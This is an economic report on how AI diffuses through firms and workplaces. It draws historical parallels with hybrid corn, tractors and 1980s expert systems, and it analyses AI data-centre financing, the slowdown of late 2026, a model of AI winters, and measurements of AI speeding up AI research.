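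Deep use remains rare even among the largest companies. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score each company from 1 to 5, based on what it said about AI in its annual reports to the US financial regulator, where false statements are illegal. In 2025, 11% of the companies scored 5, meaning AI was central to their strategy and embedded across the business. Another 10% scored 4, meaning they used AI in production and expected a financial result. Together, the two groups made up 5% of the companies in 2022. Two-thirds of the companies that scored 5 were in the technology sector.

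A company that has improved many small tasks with AI but told investors little about it would score low on this scale. This may be one reason why 21% of these very large companies count as adopters, while the Census Bureau finds that over a third of all firms with 250 or more employees use AI.

### Who took it up first

The first users of generative AI, like the first planters of hybrid corn, were relatively young and well educated, and Henseke reports the same pattern across several countries. Men also adopted it sooner. In Denmark, women in 11 occupations well suited to AI were 16 percentage points less likely than men to have used it for work, and the gap persisted even between colleagues with similar tasks. Nearly half of American workers in computing and mathematics used it, compared with only one in eight in personal services. A rank model explains much of this without any peer influence,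 because a programmer has more use than a hairdresser for a machine that writes code.

The pattern for firms is less regular. The table gives Willison's averages for the six surveys up to 4 October 2026.

| Employees | Share of US firms that used AI in the past two weeks |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

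Tractors were profitable only on farms above a certain size, but a chatbot can be worthwhile for a firm of almost any size, so the smallest firms are slightly more likely to use AI than those with 5 to 19 employees. Allen points out that very small firms are often young, and young firms are keen users. Large firms lead partly because a firm counts as a user if anyone there uses AI. If each employee independently had a 5% chance of using it, 19% of firms with four employees would have a user, as would virtually every firm with 250.

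Use of generative AI varies more between countries than between firms. In 2024, the share of workers who used it for their job ranged from under 3% to about 25% across the 35 countries Henseke studied. Workers in suitable jobs were more likely to use it in countries where more people worked with computers and more employers provided training. Everyone had access to much the same chatbots, so chatbot quality cannot explain most of these differences, although chatbots may have worked better in some languages than others.

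Rogers's categories are hard to apply while adoption is still under way. In mid-2026, 45% of American workers used generative AI for their job. If all workers eventually do, the newest users belong to the early majority. If only 50% ever do, nine-tenths of the eventual adopters have already started and the newest users are laggards. It is also unclear whether to count the worker or the firm as the adopter, since a worker may use AI in a firm that officially does not.

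The share of firms using AI paused at about 17% for only a few months in the winter of 2025–26. That is close to 16%, where Rogers's early adopters end and Moore's chasm begins, but the match is probably an accident of the survey's wording, because the share had paused at about 10% under the old Census question.

### What it has changed so far

Yotzov and colleagues asked executives how AI had affected their firms over the past three years. More than 90% reported no effect on employment, and 89% reported no effect on productivity, measured as sales per employee. Over the next three years, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% on average, and to reduce employment by 0.7%, which would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries surveyed. American employees instead expected employment at their firms to rise by 0.5%.

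An expected gain of 1.4% over three years is small compared with the 10% rise in output per worker at North Carolina's cotton mills when they adopted electricity. American executives expected a larger gain of 2.25%. Workers' own estimates of the time they save would already imply a gain of that size if they spent all of that time on equally useful work.

One reason executives have not noticed the effect is that it is small. Sales per employee can move by several percent in a year because of prices or demand, which would hide a 1% gain from AI. Another reason is that saved time does not automatically become output. Henseke cites an experiment in which Microsoft's AI assistant cut the time workers spent on email without changing the number or mix of their tasks. Some firms may also be paying for reorganisation that will raise output later, as in the productivity J-curve, and workers may overestimate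 the time they save.

Some studies find a small gain. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, estimate that AI saves 2.3% of working hours in the United States and 1.4% in Europe, and their analysis of data on firms gave effects of similar size. They found no clear sign that AI had changed employment. The evidence is weaker for big companies. Yu and colleagues found that profit margins followed a J-curve as firms moved from no adoption to deep integration, but that revenue per employee did not differ. They do not claim that AI adoption caused the pattern, and profitable companies may find it easier to pay for AI.

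Only 2% of firms have told the Census Bureau that AI has reduced their employment so far. Cuts were more common among firms that used AI in many functions and had invested in changing their operations. Once Bonney and colleagues controlled for both factors, use by individual workers made no difference. Small effects on jobs are to be expected if most adopters still use AI only lightly, so they are weak evidence of what deeper adoption would do. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues also find little sign of an overall fall in employment in the near term, but larger companies expect to cut staff, and routine clerical jobs are already declining relative to skilled technical ones.

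### Why firms hold back

In *AI's anti-change agents* (November 2026), the Axios reporter Emily Peck describes a dinner where personnel executives discussed what to do with the AI tools they had bought. One had inherited a $10 million bill with no clear account of what the money had achieved. Others thought they would need to redesign whole workflows. A workplace consultant said AI had sped up writing code but not deciding what to do with it.

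Suppose that writing code takes 30% of the time in a software project, and the rest goes to agreeing on what to build, reviewing the code and getting approval. If AI makes coding twice as fast, the project takes 15% less time. Even if AI made coding instantaneous, the project would take only 30% less time. The firm has to change the other steps to save more time, much as a factory had to move its machines.

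Concerns about AI's reliability are hard to separate from concerns about liability. Banks worry about hackers, and about who pays if an AI agent uses a customer's account to buy something the customer did not want. Rob Hornby of the consulting firm AlixPartners says companies that think they might be liable are "just stopping the activity". Many errors that would be harmless in a draft email are expensive in a payment, so a firm may sensibly let AI draft emails but not make payments.

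Yu and colleagues cite a theoretical reason for such caution. Economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showed that when a powerful technology might cause serious and irreversible harm, it can be best to adopt it slowly at first, to learn about the danger, and speed up as time passes without disaster. These firms are waiting to find out how dangerous the technology is, whereas the farmer who gained by delaying the purchase of a tractor was waiting for the machine to improve.

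Firms also need data that an AI system can use. Companies that scored 2 on Yu and colleagues' scale were still exploring, and some were investing in data and analytics before they could use AI in their operations. Smaller firms tend to lack rules and training. Among the Goldman Sachs alumni who used AI, 74% had no formal policy on employees' use of it, and 77% of all respondents said that more training and resources would help.

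Workers give similar answers. In the Danish research that Henseke describes, people who did not use ChatGPT most often said they needed training. Men more often cited restrictions by their employer, and women more often doubted that it would be useful. In its filing to sell shares to the public, the AI developer Anthropic named "the natural resistance to change within organizations" as an obstacle to its growth. Some resistance is surely real, but Anthropic also has an interest in blaming its customers rather than its product. Consultants have an interest too, because they sell the reorganisation they recommend.

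### Engineers from the AI companies

AI developers have responded by sending their own staff to install the technology. OpenAI and Anthropic both employ forward-deployed engineers, a job that the software company Palantir made well known. These engineers work with a customer's staff for weeks or months. They look for a task that a model could do, connect the model to the firm's data and software, test its answers, and show employees how to use the finished system.

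The developer supplies some of the complementary changes along with the product. Detroit Edison did the same with electric motors, and Moore gave similar advice to firms facing a chasm. Embedded engineers directly address unclear uses, poor data and lack of training. They can do less about liability, and managers who fear for their department's budget may not welcome them.

The method is also slow to scale, because engineers are scarce and each customer is different. An AI developer with 1,000 engineers, working in teams of five that spend six months with each customer, could serve 400 customers a year. That is enough to cover the S&P 500 in 15 months, but only a tiny fraction of the millions of smaller American firms. Hybrid seed companies had the same problem with the small corn plots of the South. Small firms will probably get AI mostly inside ordinary software designed for their trade,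 unless AI systems become able to do the installation themselves.

### Whether the tools were good enough

Most of the explanations above assume that AI was ready before firms were. But one of the reasons Yu and colleagues give for slow adoption is that firms used AI for small tasks because it could not reliably do more. They cite a 2026 study by Mertens and others in which even the most advanced models fell short of the average worker on most tasks, and few could handle all the tasks needed to automate a whole process.

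A process with many steps needs very high accuracy at each one. If a system gets each step right 95% of the time and no one corrects its errors, a ten-step process succeeds only about 60% of the time. With 99% accuracy per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time, and with 99.9%, about 99%. A modest improvement in the AI model can therefore turn a process that needs constant checking into one that a firm would hand over to it. On this reading, adoption follows a rank model, and the way to speed it up is to improve the technology.

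Some evidence supports this. The share of American workers who used generative AI for their job rose by only 4 percentage points in the year to the third quarter of 2025, then by 8 points in the next three quarters, as developers released much better models. Peck finds little doubt that work has changed in software engineering, where models are especially strong. Firms can also move fast when they see something they prefer. Payments to Anthropic accelerated sharply in early 2026, and by October more of Ramp's customers were paying Anthropic than OpenAI, which had led for years.

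Better models cannot explain why use varied eightfold between European countries in the same year, or why it differed so much between men and women in the same Danish workplaces. The models suited programmers, but programmers may also have changed their work first because they could rearrange it themselves and test the results at once. Economists who addressed Kevin Warsh of the Federal Reserve in November 2026 said that firms, rather than the technology, set the pace of adoption, and described use as "wide but shallow", according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026).

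Both explanations are probably partly right. The quality of the models limited how much work any firm could hand over, especially before 2026, while training, rules and management explain why some firms and countries came much closer to that limit than others. The evidence that models were too weak will go out of date soonest, because Mertens's result describes particular models, and firms that already use AI can replace those almost at once. In data that Epoch AI examined, nearly all paid use of Anthropic's models through one online marketplace moved to the newest version within two months. Like the Iowa farmers who bought fresh seed every spring, these users received each improvement without having to decide again whether to adopt the technology.

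## Expert systems and AI data centres: development that depends on investors and buyers

AI developers paid for those improvements largely with investors' money, because a new model costs a great deal before anyone buys it. Many technologies start with investors paying for development because they expect sales. Early sales encourage them to invest more, and the improved product wins over buyers who had held back, a loop that helped hybrid seed companies in the 1930s. If people adopt a technology slowly, though, investors may stop paying before it is good enough for most buyers. A lack of funding can therefore keep a better machine from ever reaching the market, whereas the tractors that some farmers couldn't get credit to buy were already on sale.

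Suppose a software firm spends $100 million a year and has sales of $10 million in the first year. If sales double every year, they cover the firm's annual costs in year 5, after investors have put in $250 million. If sales grow by 50% a year, they cover its annual costs in year 7, after investors have put in $392 million. Investors who will risk no more than $300 million would fund the firm until it covered its annual costs if sales doubled every year. With the slower growth, they would stop funding it in year 4, while sales were still growing.

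### Expert systems and the machines that ran them

An expert system is a program that applies rules from human specialists to the facts of a case and recommends a decision. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist and wrote down rules such as "if the cabinet has no free slot, add a second cabinet". According to Software Memories' *AI memories*, any product on the market could handle tens of rules and a good one could handle hundreds, but only a few systems ever needed thousands.

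In the 1980s the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used an expert system called XCON to check that each customer's order included the right parts. American Express used one to advise staff on whether to approve unusual card purchases, and Campbell Soup used one to diagnose faults in the cookers that sterilise its tins. LIMSWiki's *Expert system* recounts that British researchers turned a large part of the 1981 British Nationality Act into rules.

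Companies, investors and governments then put money into the field. Japan's government launched its Fifth Generation computer project in 1982, and the American and British governments soon started their own programmes. Many developers wrote their systems in Lisp, a programming language that AI researchers favoured, and bought computers designed to run it. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) described these "AI machines" as new and low-cost. Programmers could use them to work out what a system should do while they were building it.

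Forecasters had predicted a $4 billion market for expert systems, but the real one was about a tenth of that size, as Gill (1995) reports in *Early Expert-Systems*. The foreword to Feigenbaum's *The Rise of the Expert Company* (1988), a book about firms that used expert systems, criticizes AI's promoters for promising to replace skilled professionals when the first applications seemed trivial. In 1985 the market research firm INPUT cited Ada Lovelace, who wrote about Charles Babbage's mechanical computer in the 1840s, as saying that people first overrate such inventions and then undervalue them. INPUT was certain that expert systems would follow this cycle but could not tell how far along they were.

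The makers of specialised hardware suffered first. The trade newsletter *Expert Systems Strategies*, looking back on 1989, reported that the makers of Lisp machines, and most firms that sold AI languages and tools, had been through three hard years. IBM, DEC and Sun, which sold ordinary computers to the companies that used expert systems, had done reasonably well and saw expert systems as one of the more promising ways to sell hardware in the 1990s. Ordinary workstations could by then run the same programs more cheaply, so customers could drop the special machines and keep the software. The collapse of the Lisp machine is therefore weak evidence that expert systems themselves had failed.

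### What became of the early systems

Gill traced a set of early commercial expert systems to find out how many had lasted. Between 1987 and 1992, most of them fell into disuse or their owners abandoned them, but about a third continued to thrive. Gill concluded that the systems had not generally disappeared because they missed their technical or economic targets. The more important reasons were managerial:

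- Users did not accept the system.
- The company could not keep the people who had built it.
- Nobody managed the change from developing the system to maintaining it.
- The company's priorities moved elsewhere.

Yoon, Guimaraes and O'Neal (1995), in *Exploring the factors associated with expert systems success*, reached similar conclusions. Their advice to companies included shaping users' expectations, choosing the right specialists to learn from, and understanding how a system would affect its users' jobs.

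These findings separate technical failure from loss of organisational support, but the line between them is not clear. An expert system could not update itself, so someone had to rewrite its rules whenever products, prices or regulations changed. If a tenth of the rules go out of date each year and nobody replaces them, more than a quarter are wrong after three years. A system could meet every target at its launch and be useless soon after its builder changed jobs. The company would see this as a staffing problem, but a technology that needed less upkeep would not have had it. Expert systems also could not learn from data, and their designers assumed that specialists already knew the necessary rules, as Software Memories points out. These limits probably explain why the market was so small, while management explains much of why some systems survived and others did not.

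The funding loop did break for the specialised firms. Gill reports that many AI vendors failed or reorganised completely, major companies cut back their commitment, and Wall Street became disillusioned. But the hardware makers' troubles began in about 1987, when companies were just starting to abandon their systems, so the abandoned systems cannot have caused most of those early losses. Cheaper ordinary computers are a better explanation. Investors' disappointment probably did more damage afterwards, when fewer firms were left to improve the tools.

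### Who pays for AI data centres

AI developers train and run their models in data centres, large buildings full of specialised computers. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, the largest of the companies known as hyperscalers, together invested roughly $150 billion in 2023, much of it in data centres. Capital Economics, a research firm, expects hyperscalers' spending to double to around $800 billion in 2026 and reach $1 trillion in 2027, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* (2026).

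The hyperscalers earn enough to pay for much of their investment themselves. Estrada (2026), in *What bubble?*, reports JPMorgan's forecast that in 2027 their existing businesses will bring in more than $900 billion of cash, but they will invest more than $1.1 trillion. The difference has to come from lenders and shareholders. JPMorgan expects worldwide AI investment of $5.5 trillion through 2030, with debt funding $4.1 trillion, about three-quarters of the total. More than $2.1 trillion of that debt would be bonds from companies with strong credit.

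Loans for data centres cover more than 85% of the cost on average, and in some cases more than 90%. If the owner of a $1 billion data centre borrows $850 million, a 15% fall in the building's value wipes out the owner's stake. The owner must also pay interest from the start, whether or not customers have arrived. Lenders are usually less willing than shareholders to wait if adoption is slow.

Smaller firms that rent out AI computing, known as neoclouds, are the most exposed because they have no other business to support them. CoreWeave, one of the largest, has borrowed heavily to buy chips. On 14 October 2026 its bonds traded at distressed prices and its shares fell by up to 17%, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, IREN Stocks Tumble* (2026). CoreWeave's chief executive called the market irrational and said that signed orders would more than cover the debt.

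Many of the orders for computing come from two AI developers. OpenAI has signed up for around $750 billion of it by the end of the decade, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Over four years that would be nearly $190 billion a year, almost four times its current annualised revenue. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to at least $265.6 billion through June 2030. That is about $66 billion a year, roughly its current revenue. Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and sell it computing, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), so part of what they earn from Anthropic may be money that they or other investors put in.

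The two developers' revenue has grown very fast. The table shows annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year. The figures come mainly from *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) and Hindustan Times. The September figure for Anthropic is its third-quarter revenue multiplied by four.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | about $21 billion | $9 billion |
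| July–August 2026 | over $40 billion | $65 billion |
| September 2026 | about $50 billion | about $67 billion |
| End of November 2026 | $50 billion | not known |

Anthropic made its first operating profit, almost $1 billion, in April to June 2026. Its reported loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year is misleading because $72.4 billion of it is an accounting charge that reflects the company's rising value. Its operating loss for that half-year was $693 million.

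### The revenue needed to repay the money

According to the most quoted estimate, from JPMorgan, the AI build-out would cost more than $5 trillion over five years and could need $650 billion of revenue a year to earn a 10% return. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *How is AI being monetized* equates this to $35 a month from every iPhone user.

The estimate depends heavily on how long the equipment lasts. If investors received all of the $650 billion a year, which is 13% of $5 trillion, they would recover their money with a 10% return in a little over 15 years, according to the formula for a tractor's yearly cost. If everything wore out after five years, they would need $1.3 trillion a year for the same return. A more realistic mix might be $3 trillion of chips and other equipment that last five years and $2 trillion of buildings and power supply that last twenty, which would require about $1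 trillion a year. None of these sums covers electricity, staff or the developers' own research.

Forecasts of both spending and the revenue needed have risen since then. The second row below applies JPMorgan's original 13% to its newer spending forecast.

| Estimate | Spending | Revenue needed |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan, original | more than $5 trillion over five years | $650 billion a year for a 10% return |
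| JPMorgan's spending forecast of June 2026 | $5.5 trillion through 2030 | $715 billion a year |
| Gartner, October 2026 | $7.5 trillion, 2025–2030 | $8.5 trillion in all by 2030 for a 12% return |
| Capital Economics, November 2026 | about $1 trillion a year, if firms keep it up | $2 trillion a year by the early 2030s |

The research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) expects data-centre owners to receive no more than $3.6 trillion of the $8.5 trillion, according to Hong (2026) in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*. Gartner warns that if spending continues at the current pace, owners may have to write off more than $3.5 trillion by the end of 2030.

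Gartner's gap probably makes the problem look worse than it is. The $8.5 trillion seems to require that owners recover all their spending by 2030, including nearly $2 trillion spent in that year alone. A data centre that opens in 2030 will have had little time to earn anything. Gartner thinks the 12% return could arrive at the end of 2032 at the earliest. The forecast is therefore mostly about delay, which is still expensive for owners who have borrowed and whose equipment is ageing.

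You and Bye cite an estimate that the whole market for generative AI is approaching $200 billion a year. If sales tripled every year, as the largest developers' sales recently have, they would reach $715 billion a year in about 14 months. At 50% annual growth, that would take a little over three years. At 25%, it would take nearly six, and many of today's chips would be obsolete by then.

Data-centre owners receive only part of what customers pay for AI. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, or 55% of its revenue. If that share were typical, customers would have to spend $1.3 trillion a year for $715 billion to reach the owners. Customer spending would take more than four and a half years to reach that level at 50% annual growth. Companies such as Google that own both the models and the data centres keep more of each dollar, so the spending required is between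 $715 billion and $1.3 trillion a year.

### The slowdown of late 2026

From July to September 2026, American developers started building data centres with 8.4 gigawatts of capacity, measured by the electricity they will use. That was 28% less than in the previous quarter, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026), which counts new foundations and steel in satellite images. The number of buildings fell from 96 to 65. Capacity started was still 55% higher than in the same quarter of 2025. In October, construction starts recovered to 4.6 gigawatts, the second-highest monthly total on record, though three very large buildings accounted for more than a third of that.

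Richter (2026), in *No Inflection Point Yet*, reports government statistics showing that spending on data-centre construction in September was 90% higher than a year earlier, at an annual rate of $96 billion. This can be consistent with the slowdown, because builders spend money for many months after a project starts, so the September figure mostly reflects decisions from the spring or earlier. A downturn would appear first in construction starts. In October, Christian (2026), in *There Are Signs of Serious Trouble in the Data Center Industry*, described a huge number of projects falling through, but this is hard to interpret because companies announce far more data centres than they build.

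Investors have been more pessimistic than builders. American technology shares lost about $3 trillion in early November. Shares in suppliers of generators, cooling systems and cables had been falling since June and have lost $4.2 trillion, according to a *Financial Times* analysis summarised in Asharq Al-Awsat's *أسهم الشركات المستفيدة من طفرة مراكز البيانات تخسر 4.2 تريليون دولار*. Caterpillar's shares fell 44% from their June peak while its unfilled orders reached a record $78 billion. The investor Paul Kedrosky warns that such order books can mislead, because customers who fear a shortage may order the same equipment twice.

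People disagree about why investors became alarmed. Some blame the midterm elections, in which voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Nine states with 41% of planned capacity now have a governor or governor-elect who has promised or imposed a pause on building. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) instead blames weak revenue, and points out that AI shares fell before the vote, with CoreWeave and other neoclouds dropping after Gartner published its forecast in mid-October. The timing supports this explanation but does not prove it, since investors could see the polls and protests before November.

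Money for AI has not run out. Richter estimates that the twelve biggest AI companies hold $1.1 trillion in cash. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that Meta was seeking up to $95 billion from shareholders in October. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November in the largest public share sale ever, and by early December its shares were 45% above the offer price. If supplier funding is becoming a limit, it has first affected heavily indebted neoclouds rather than the leading developers.

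### Whether revenue has levelled off

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September and about the same two months later, nearly 20% below its internal forecast. People familiar with the matter blamed the weak reception of its GPT-6.2 model. Blodget (2026) argued in October, in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, that Anthropic had stalled too. Its quarterly revenue rose from $11.6 billion to $16.8 billion, but most of that rise seems to have come before the quarter began. If Anthropic earned $5.4 billion in July, as its annualised figure suggests, it averaged $5.7 billion a month in August and September. The economist Robin Hanson says on Overcoming Bias that AI firms' revenue has plateaued far below what could justify current spending.

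Two or three months is too short a time to establish a plateau, however. The two companies' combined revenue had grown three and a half times between January and August, and OpenAI's sales had just jumped after the launch of GPT-6 in September. You and Bye had predicted in August that growth might pause. They compare revenue growth to a stack of S-curves, in which each big improvement, such as the first good chatbot or the first reliable coding agent, opens a new market that fills up over a year or so. If that is right, revenue could stay flat until the next big improvement and then climb again. Investors would have to keep paying for development during the pause, when the funding loop is most fragile.

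Revenue is also a poor measure of adoption when prices are changing. MacCarthy and Klaus report that companies are moving routine work from expensive models to cheaper ones that anyone can download, and that Goldman Sachs has restricted advanced AI tools to its engineers. Switching to a cheaper model cuts developers' revenue even if the customer uses AI for more work. American firms' use of AI was still rising in early autumn, so adoption and revenue may have moved in different directions. Cheap AI helps users such as farmers and office managers, but it makes it harder for investors to recover $5 trillion.

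Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, writes in Mint that mainstream businesses are adopting AI slowly while developers are under pressure to show revenue. If a slowdown in data centre construction makes computing scarce, he argues, investors will have to put more of it into serving paying customers and less into developing new models. Rajan, MacCarthy and Klaus all welcome this because they think most businesses cannot yet use the models that already exist. Their argument assumes that current models are good enough for most work, which is doubtful if firms are holding back partly because AI still makes too many mistakes.

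### How alike the two cases are

| | Expert systems in the 1980s | AI data centres, 2023–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | forecast of a $4 billion market | nearly $1 trillion of AI infrastructure spending in 2026 |
| Sales | roughly a tenth of the forecast | approaching $200 billion a year |
| Assets with other uses | few Lisp machines, but the software ran on ordinary computers | buildings, power supply and, for some years, chips |
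| State support | national research programmes, which governments later cut or let end | mostly private money, with growing opposition in several states |

Customers already pay large sums for AI, which gives it one important advantage over expert systems, whose sales never exceeded a small fraction of what investors expected. But AI investors have also bet far more, and their spending this year is about five times the AI industry's sales. Lenders could therefore lose money even if sales are strong.

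Companies' internal difficulties look similar in both periods. Managers who cannot say what their AI tools have achieved resemble those who lost interest in expert systems, and Gartner argues that both financial investment and the readiness of people and processes shape AI adoption. AI may prove more durable because a firm that uses a chatbot receives improvements from the developer, whereas an expert system's rules went out of date when its builder left. Those improvements will continue only as long as somebody pays the developer to make them.

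Governments now have stronger economic reasons to prevent a collapse. Capital Economics estimates that AI investment added 0.3 percentage points to American economic growth in 2025. It also thinks that a 20% fall in share prices would lower output by about 1%, mainly because richer households would spend less. The loss of Lisp machines had no comparable effect. Even so, governments might not rescue unpopular data centres.

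### What a crash leaves behind

Some economists think a collapse in AI investment would do less harm to the technology than to its investors. Carlota Perez argued in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) that major technologies spread in two periods, installation and deployment, with a financial crash between them. During installation, speculators pay for far more infrastructure than anyone can yet use profitably. During deployment, businesses and governments put it to productive use. The British railway mania of the 1840s ruined many shareholders but left the country with its main lines. Telephone companies overbuilt fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s, and later internet services ran over it cheaply.

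On this view, slow adoption does not stop development for good, because the overspending pays for equipment that later adopters need. The theory fits a few historical cases, and Perez chose the dates of each period in hindsight, so investors in 2026 cannot use it to tell whether a crash is near.

The main reason to doubt that AI would follow the same path is that its chips lose their value much faster. A railway embankment lasts a century, and unused fibre was still good a decade later. Gartner expects spending on rented AI computing to grow from $66 billion in 2027 to $174 billion in 2030, and thinks that is too slow for most providers to recover their investment before the current chips need replacing, according to IT-Online's *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* (2026). Richter notes that the equipment inside a data centre costs more than the building.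 Most of the money has therefore gone into equipment that would not still be useful after a ten-year wait.

This objection is weaker if the wait is short. An owner who has already paid for a chip should keep running it as long as customers pay more than the cost of electricity and upkeep, just as owners of old steam-powered factories kept using their shafts. If a neocloud goes bankrupt, a new owner can buy its chips cheaply and charge less, so businesses might adopt AI faster than before the crash. The buildings, grid connections and knowledge of how to train models would remain useful for decades. Much of the investment would probably still be useful after a three-year slump, but after ten years mostly empty buildings and their power supplies would be left.

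### A model of booms and busts

An "AI winter" is a period when funding for AI collapses, as it did in the late 1980s. *Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) models mathematically how investment and diffusion could produce a cycle of rising and collapsing funding. The paper uses "diffusion" to mean that progress in one technology enlarges the market for related ones, as better chips did for software, not that a product spreads among buyers.

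The model starts with ten technologies, each linked to five others. Every technology grows along a logistic curve with speed r towards a ceiling, which rises at the diffusion rate σ while its neighbours are more developed than it is. Development stagnates early and at a low level when growth is fast and diffusion is slow, but lasts much longer and goes further when growth is slow and diffusion is fast. This is probably because fast-growing technologies all reach their ceilings before any of them has done much to raise the others'. This part of the model doesn't produce booms and busts.

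The cycles come from a model of a single market with supply x, demand y and investment z:

- Change in supply: bz − dx
- Change in demand: ry(1 − y/u) − αxy
- Change in investment: αxy − cz

Here u is the size of the market, and b, c and d are fixed rates. Sales, αxy, use up demand and bring in new investment, so α sets how strongly sales feed investment. With Roman and Bertolotti's values, the product dies out if α is below 0.001, because sales never attract enough money to keep supply going. The market settles down if α is between 0.001 and about 0.005, and cycles forever if α is higher. In each cycle, unmet demand attracts investment, supply arrives late and uses up the demand, investment falls, and then demand recovers.

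When they combined the two models, the cycles became irregular and began at lower levels of investment. Raising either α or σ far enough caused them. With α at 0.001, the market was stable when σ was 0.001 and chaotic when it was 0.005. Each boom was generally larger than the last, and demand eventually collapsed to zero. Networks in which a few technologies had most of the links became unstable sooner.

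Roman and Bertolotti conclude that a new AI winter is plausible but not inevitable, and recommend slower investment and more sharing of knowledge. Their results only partly support sharing knowledge, because faster diffusion prevents stagnation in the first model but causes booms and busts in the combined one. They also did not fit the numbers to real markets, and their best visual match is to sales of digital collectibles (NFTs), a much less serious market than computing.

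In the model, investment also follows sales, whereas AI investors have paid for data centres years before the customers arrived, mostly with borrowed money. Debt could make a real bust sharper than the simulated one, because worried lenders can refuse new loans within a week, while investment in the model declines only at a fixed rate.

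## Which limits would change if development were automated

Investors in AI are paying partly for the prospect that AI systems will develop their own successors. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, provides the best evidence of how far this has gone. METR's researchers spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

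METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI caused around 80% of the speed-up, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic's researchers still direct the work and use the models mainly as assistants.

The estimate has weaknesses, several of which METR pointed out. It relies partly on an index of benchmark scores, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed with many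 of the conclusions but said "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the research.

A few weeks earlier, Google DeepMind had reached a different conclusion about itself. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. AI wrote more than 75% of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of changes still needed human edits, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026). The laboratory's index of model ability had risen by 0.118 points a month since April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. That is 30% faster, which is at the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic, but six months of scores were too few to rule out chance. The two findings therefore conflict less than they seem to. By late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, was crediting self-improvement for its recent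 gains, according to Mathur's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026). The October report is better evidence than an interview, though it may already be out of date.

### Why faster coding has not sped up research as much

Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, the company as a whole could be only twice as productive, because research also needs ideas, judgement and computing power for experiments, and AI may not have increased these as much.

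In a July note, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's researchers, who were producing eight times as much code as before. The resulting increase in research depends on how easily code can make up for a shortage of other work, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is low, extra code adds little research unless the other work keeps up with it.

Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time on coding, and that they now divide their time in the best way. If AI makes coding g times as fast, a standard formula gives the factor by which research output rises:

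- With σ = 0.5: 4 / (1 + 1/√g)²
- With σ = 1: √g

If σ is 0.5, coding must be about 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code. That speedup matches METR's figure for work of this kind, and it raises research output to 2.7 times its old level. If σ is 1, coding need only be 8 times as fast, and research output is 2.8 times its old level. The amount of code is therefore almost no help in determining which value is right. But if coding became ten times faster again, output would reach only 3.5 times its old level with σ at 0.5, compared with 8.9 times with σ at 1. If σ is 0.5, output could not exceed 4 times its old level until AI also sped up the rest of the work.

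AI is starting to do some development work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this view, which had changed several times during the study.

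These are all measurements of AI research, which takes place on computers and has goals that are relatively easy to score. They do not show that AI has automated the design of tractors or medicines to the same degree, but they make it reasonable to ask how the spread of technology would change if it had.

### Hybrid corn with instant invention

Donald Jones found a way to produce affordable hybrid corn seed in 1918. Corn Belt farmers could buy hybrids from about 1925, and by 1946 the seed covered about 70% of American corn land. If the work between 1918 and 1925 had taken no time, farmers would have reached 70% in 21 years instead of 28. By this simple estimate, automated development would have saved a quarter of the time, because the rest was adoption.

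But the 21 years also include a lot of development, because breeders had to adapt hybrids to each region. In the earlier example of a country that grows half its corn in Iowa and half in Georgia, hybrids' national share takes more than 18 years to climb from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. If Georgia's farmers got their seed early enough to start in the same year as Iowa's, and each state still adopted at its own speed, the climb would take 7 years.

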